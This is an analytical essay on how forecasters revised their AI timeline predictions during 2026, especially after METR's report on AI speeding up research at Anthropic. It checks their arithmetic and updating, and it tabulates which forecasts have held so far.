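By August the group was looking for methods that didn't depend on such an uncertain requirement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added one based on revenue and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2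 doublings, or 21 months, so the method predicts an automated coder in May 2028.

Kokotajlo could have chosen a faster rate. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months for the part above 1. Allowing for an unusually strong model lengthened this to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same calculation gives November 2027.

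All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence, but he had chosen the main inputs to all of them. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they had mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. The group estimated that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

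### The November revision

Five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

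Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Everyone in the group now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that a top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on these forecasts.

They estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

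| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift from each additional ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

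The data alone explain some of the change. If the remaining work stays the same but progress is 1.9 times as fast as a forecaster had assumed, the remaining time is divided by 1.9. Kokotajlo's median of about the end of 2028 was 26 months away, so it moves to about the end of 2027. If Lifland's earlier median was the middle of 2030, it moves only to October 2028. To get to 2027, he needed other evidence or an assumption that progress would speed up further. This calculation also overstates how much of the change the data explain, because the August forecasts already included some acceleration.

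The February 2027 date depends most on the model. The group ran many simulations with different assumptions and kept those that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. Few did, so the date rests on unusual simulations, in which AI's research judgement typically already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, another uncertain figure, the estimate moved noticeably later.

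The filter also assumes that the 1.7 is correct. Suppose METR's evidence would suggest a figure near 1.7 half the time if the true figure were at least that high, and 10% of the time if it were lower. A forecaster who started with a 4% probability that the true figure was at least 1.7 should then go up to only about 17%. Someone who fully trusted the August model should therefore have suspected that METR's figure was too high, while someone who trusted METR should have doubted the model, including the simulations that survived the filter. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions.

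Their case doesn't depend on the full model, though, because extending recent progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, also gives 2027. That extrapolation still requires a guess about how good AI's research judgement is and how good it has to get. Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from different companies.

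Lifland had been more cautious about earlier models. When the model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than an automated coder, he chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 had been the better forecast. A similar allowance seems warranted for the November post, which the group wrote quickly. The group warned of possible errors but thought them very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

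Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If companies didn't slow down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked.

### What counted as news

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method used to train ChatGPT from human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also revised his expectations sharply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government would arrive within a year if nobody slows down. Speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI, he said that a risk he had thought of as hypothetical had become severe even over the next six to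 twelve months.

In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano expects capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. The comparison with mathematics only partly supports this forecast, because a choice of research direction is much harder to check than a proof.

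Cotra reached a similar level of alarm by extrapolating the feedback loop. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that she and Christiano are married, and that the people most worried about these risks form a small community. Their forecasts may be right, but they are not independent. Most people in that community still expected extreme risks to be a few years away.

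Mowshowitz argues that people who updated on METR's findings should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. The AI Futures Project's August calculation supports him, since the survey data the group had then would have given an earlier date if taken at face value. But companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, and staff surveys are poor evidence of uplift. Someone who distrusted both could reasonably wait for outsiders to examine the companies' records. Whether the update came late therefore depends on how far people should have believed the companies.

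Others barely changed their expectations because they wanted different evidence. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones found the redacted report "missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis suggests that much of the acceleration came from faster growth in inputs such as spending, though it doesn't establish how much AI contributed. Naam gives more weight to records of real work than to benchmarks. Judged by those records, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of tasks AI could do by a factor of more than 100.

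Naam notes that exponential growth would close a gap that large in only seven doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach the predicted level 28 months late. The forecast's dates would slip by years rather than decades, unless the gap keeps widening, as Naam thinks it does.

OpenAI published the most useful new evidence later in November. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found its models' progress had sped up only slightly, even though many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. This counts against METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

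Forecasters who revised their expectations sharply after METR's report should therefore have reversed part of that revision. Suppose a forecaster was 70% confident that AI can nearly double the pace at any leading laboratory that relies on it. If a small increase at OpenAI had a 30% chance when that is true and an 80% chance when it is false, seeing the small increase should lower the forecaster's confidence to 47%. Confidence should fall less if OpenAI's pauses in training over the summer held its models back.

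Revenue is another test of whether AI progress has sped up. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled in speed. In August the AI Futures Project had found that a leading company's annualised revenue grew tenfold for every 15 ECI points. At that ratio, a gain of 29 points a year would mean revenue growing about 86-fold, but the group was assuming five- to sevenfold growth. The comparison isn't decisive, since unreleased models bring in no revenue and a company may use its chips for research instead of serving customers. Still, we'd expect customers to notice eventually if AI were improving twice as fast as before.

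### Slower forecasts

FRI's larger panel expected AI to develop much more slowly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), FRI reported a median 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition is demanding because AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

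Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave earlier dates. In late July 2026 their median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker milestone requires one system to pass tests that include a school mathematics exam, a conversation test and an old video game. The stronger one adds harder tests, including assembling a model car, so it depends on robotics as well as software.

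None of these milestones is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. AI might take over AI research in 2027 and still be worse than a good lawyer or unable to build a model car, although people who expect a self-sustaining acceleration think it would soon gain those abilities too. FRI surveyed its panel in April and May, and the Metaculus medians date from July, so these figures can't reflect the forecasters' reactions to METR's report.

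Forecasters who agree about benchmark scores can also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it. A high score should move Lifland's forecast more than Erdil's, so a forecaster who makes a small update isn't necessarily stubborn.

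Benchmark data have little bearing on some sceptics' reasons. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, told Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, faster progress on these models won't produce it. Toby Ord made a prediction that will be easier to check in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

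### Forecasts that can be scored

In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, revised his expectations away from very short timelines to AGI. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that METR's time horizon doubles every 170 days. At that rate, it would take four years before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, the level at which Greenblatt thought automation might start to speed up research substantially.

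Four years at a doubling time of 170 days is about 8.6 doublings. At the doubling time of about 110 days that METR reported in November 2026, those doublings would take 2.6 years, ending in spring 2028 instead of summer 2029. Greenblatt had acknowledged that he wasn't confident in extrapolating so far and that growth might speed up, but his central rate was too slow.

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This was far too low if METR's figure of about 1.7 is right. But at the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. OpenAI's small increase might also be within it.

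Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). When asked what evidence would change their minds, the researchers named milestones rather than dates. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The two groups also had different incentives. One participant said that academics who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being mocked as cranks, while sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress.

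One company researcher suggested a 40-hour time horizon and guessed that it was about five doublings away. Five doublings would have taken until mid-2028 at seven months each, METR's long-run rate at the time, or until spring 2027 at four months each. METR estimates that AI reached 40 hours in autumn 2026. Another participant proposed a tenfold uplift for AI researchers. Anthropic staff have reported larger uplifts, but only in informal polls. Some participants expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, and companies had begun to do so by late 2026. Others would wait until companies no longer needed human researchers, which hadn't happened.

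The table lists the clearest forecasts and how they stood at the end of November 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | End of 2026 | Too low by METR's central figure, but within its wider range |
| Kokotajlo's model: less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | November 2026 | It happened, by METR's central figure |
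| Cotra: tasks of about 100 hours are a reasonable expectation for the end of 2026 | End of 2026 | About 40 hours by autumn |
| Clark: AI research with no human involvement won't happen in 2026 | End of 2026 | Correct so far |
| Greenblatt: about a 6% chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |
| AI Futures Project: a superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
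| Clark: more than a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 | End of 2028 | Open |
| METR's pilot study: a 20% or 8% chance of a threefold acceleration | Start of 2029 | Open |

Clark relayed Cotra's forecast in May. Going from a 40-hour horizon to 100 hours would take another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the latest rate, so her forecast may be somewhat too optimistic. Greenblatt's 6% comes from Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, where he defined "powerful AI" himself because Anthropic's prediction was too vague to score.

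The record contains more signs that forecasters underestimated AI progress than that they overestimated it. METR's figures suggest that Greenblatt expected too little acceleration in 2026 and that the AI Futures Project was wrong to move its dates later in December 2025. FRI said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row during 2026. Repeatedly updating too little would produce this pattern, but if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

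These signs are weaker than they look because several of them depend on the same measurement. If AI sped up work at Anthropic by a factor of only about 1.2, Greenblatt was right, the speed-up was consistent with Kokotajlo's model, and the large November revisions were overreactions. Even if an event forecast at 4% clearly happened, that would prove little by itself, since a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 25 events a 4% chance each should expect one of them to happen.

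The next few results will provide little evidence either. Greenblatt gave a 94% chance that "powerful AI" would not have arrived by early 2027. If it hasn't, that would favour Greenblatt over someone who gave the same outcome 50%, but by a ratio of less than 2. The forecasts for the end of 2027 are bolder and will be more informative. But many of them relied on METR's report, so if they turn out wrong together, that should count as little more than one mistake.
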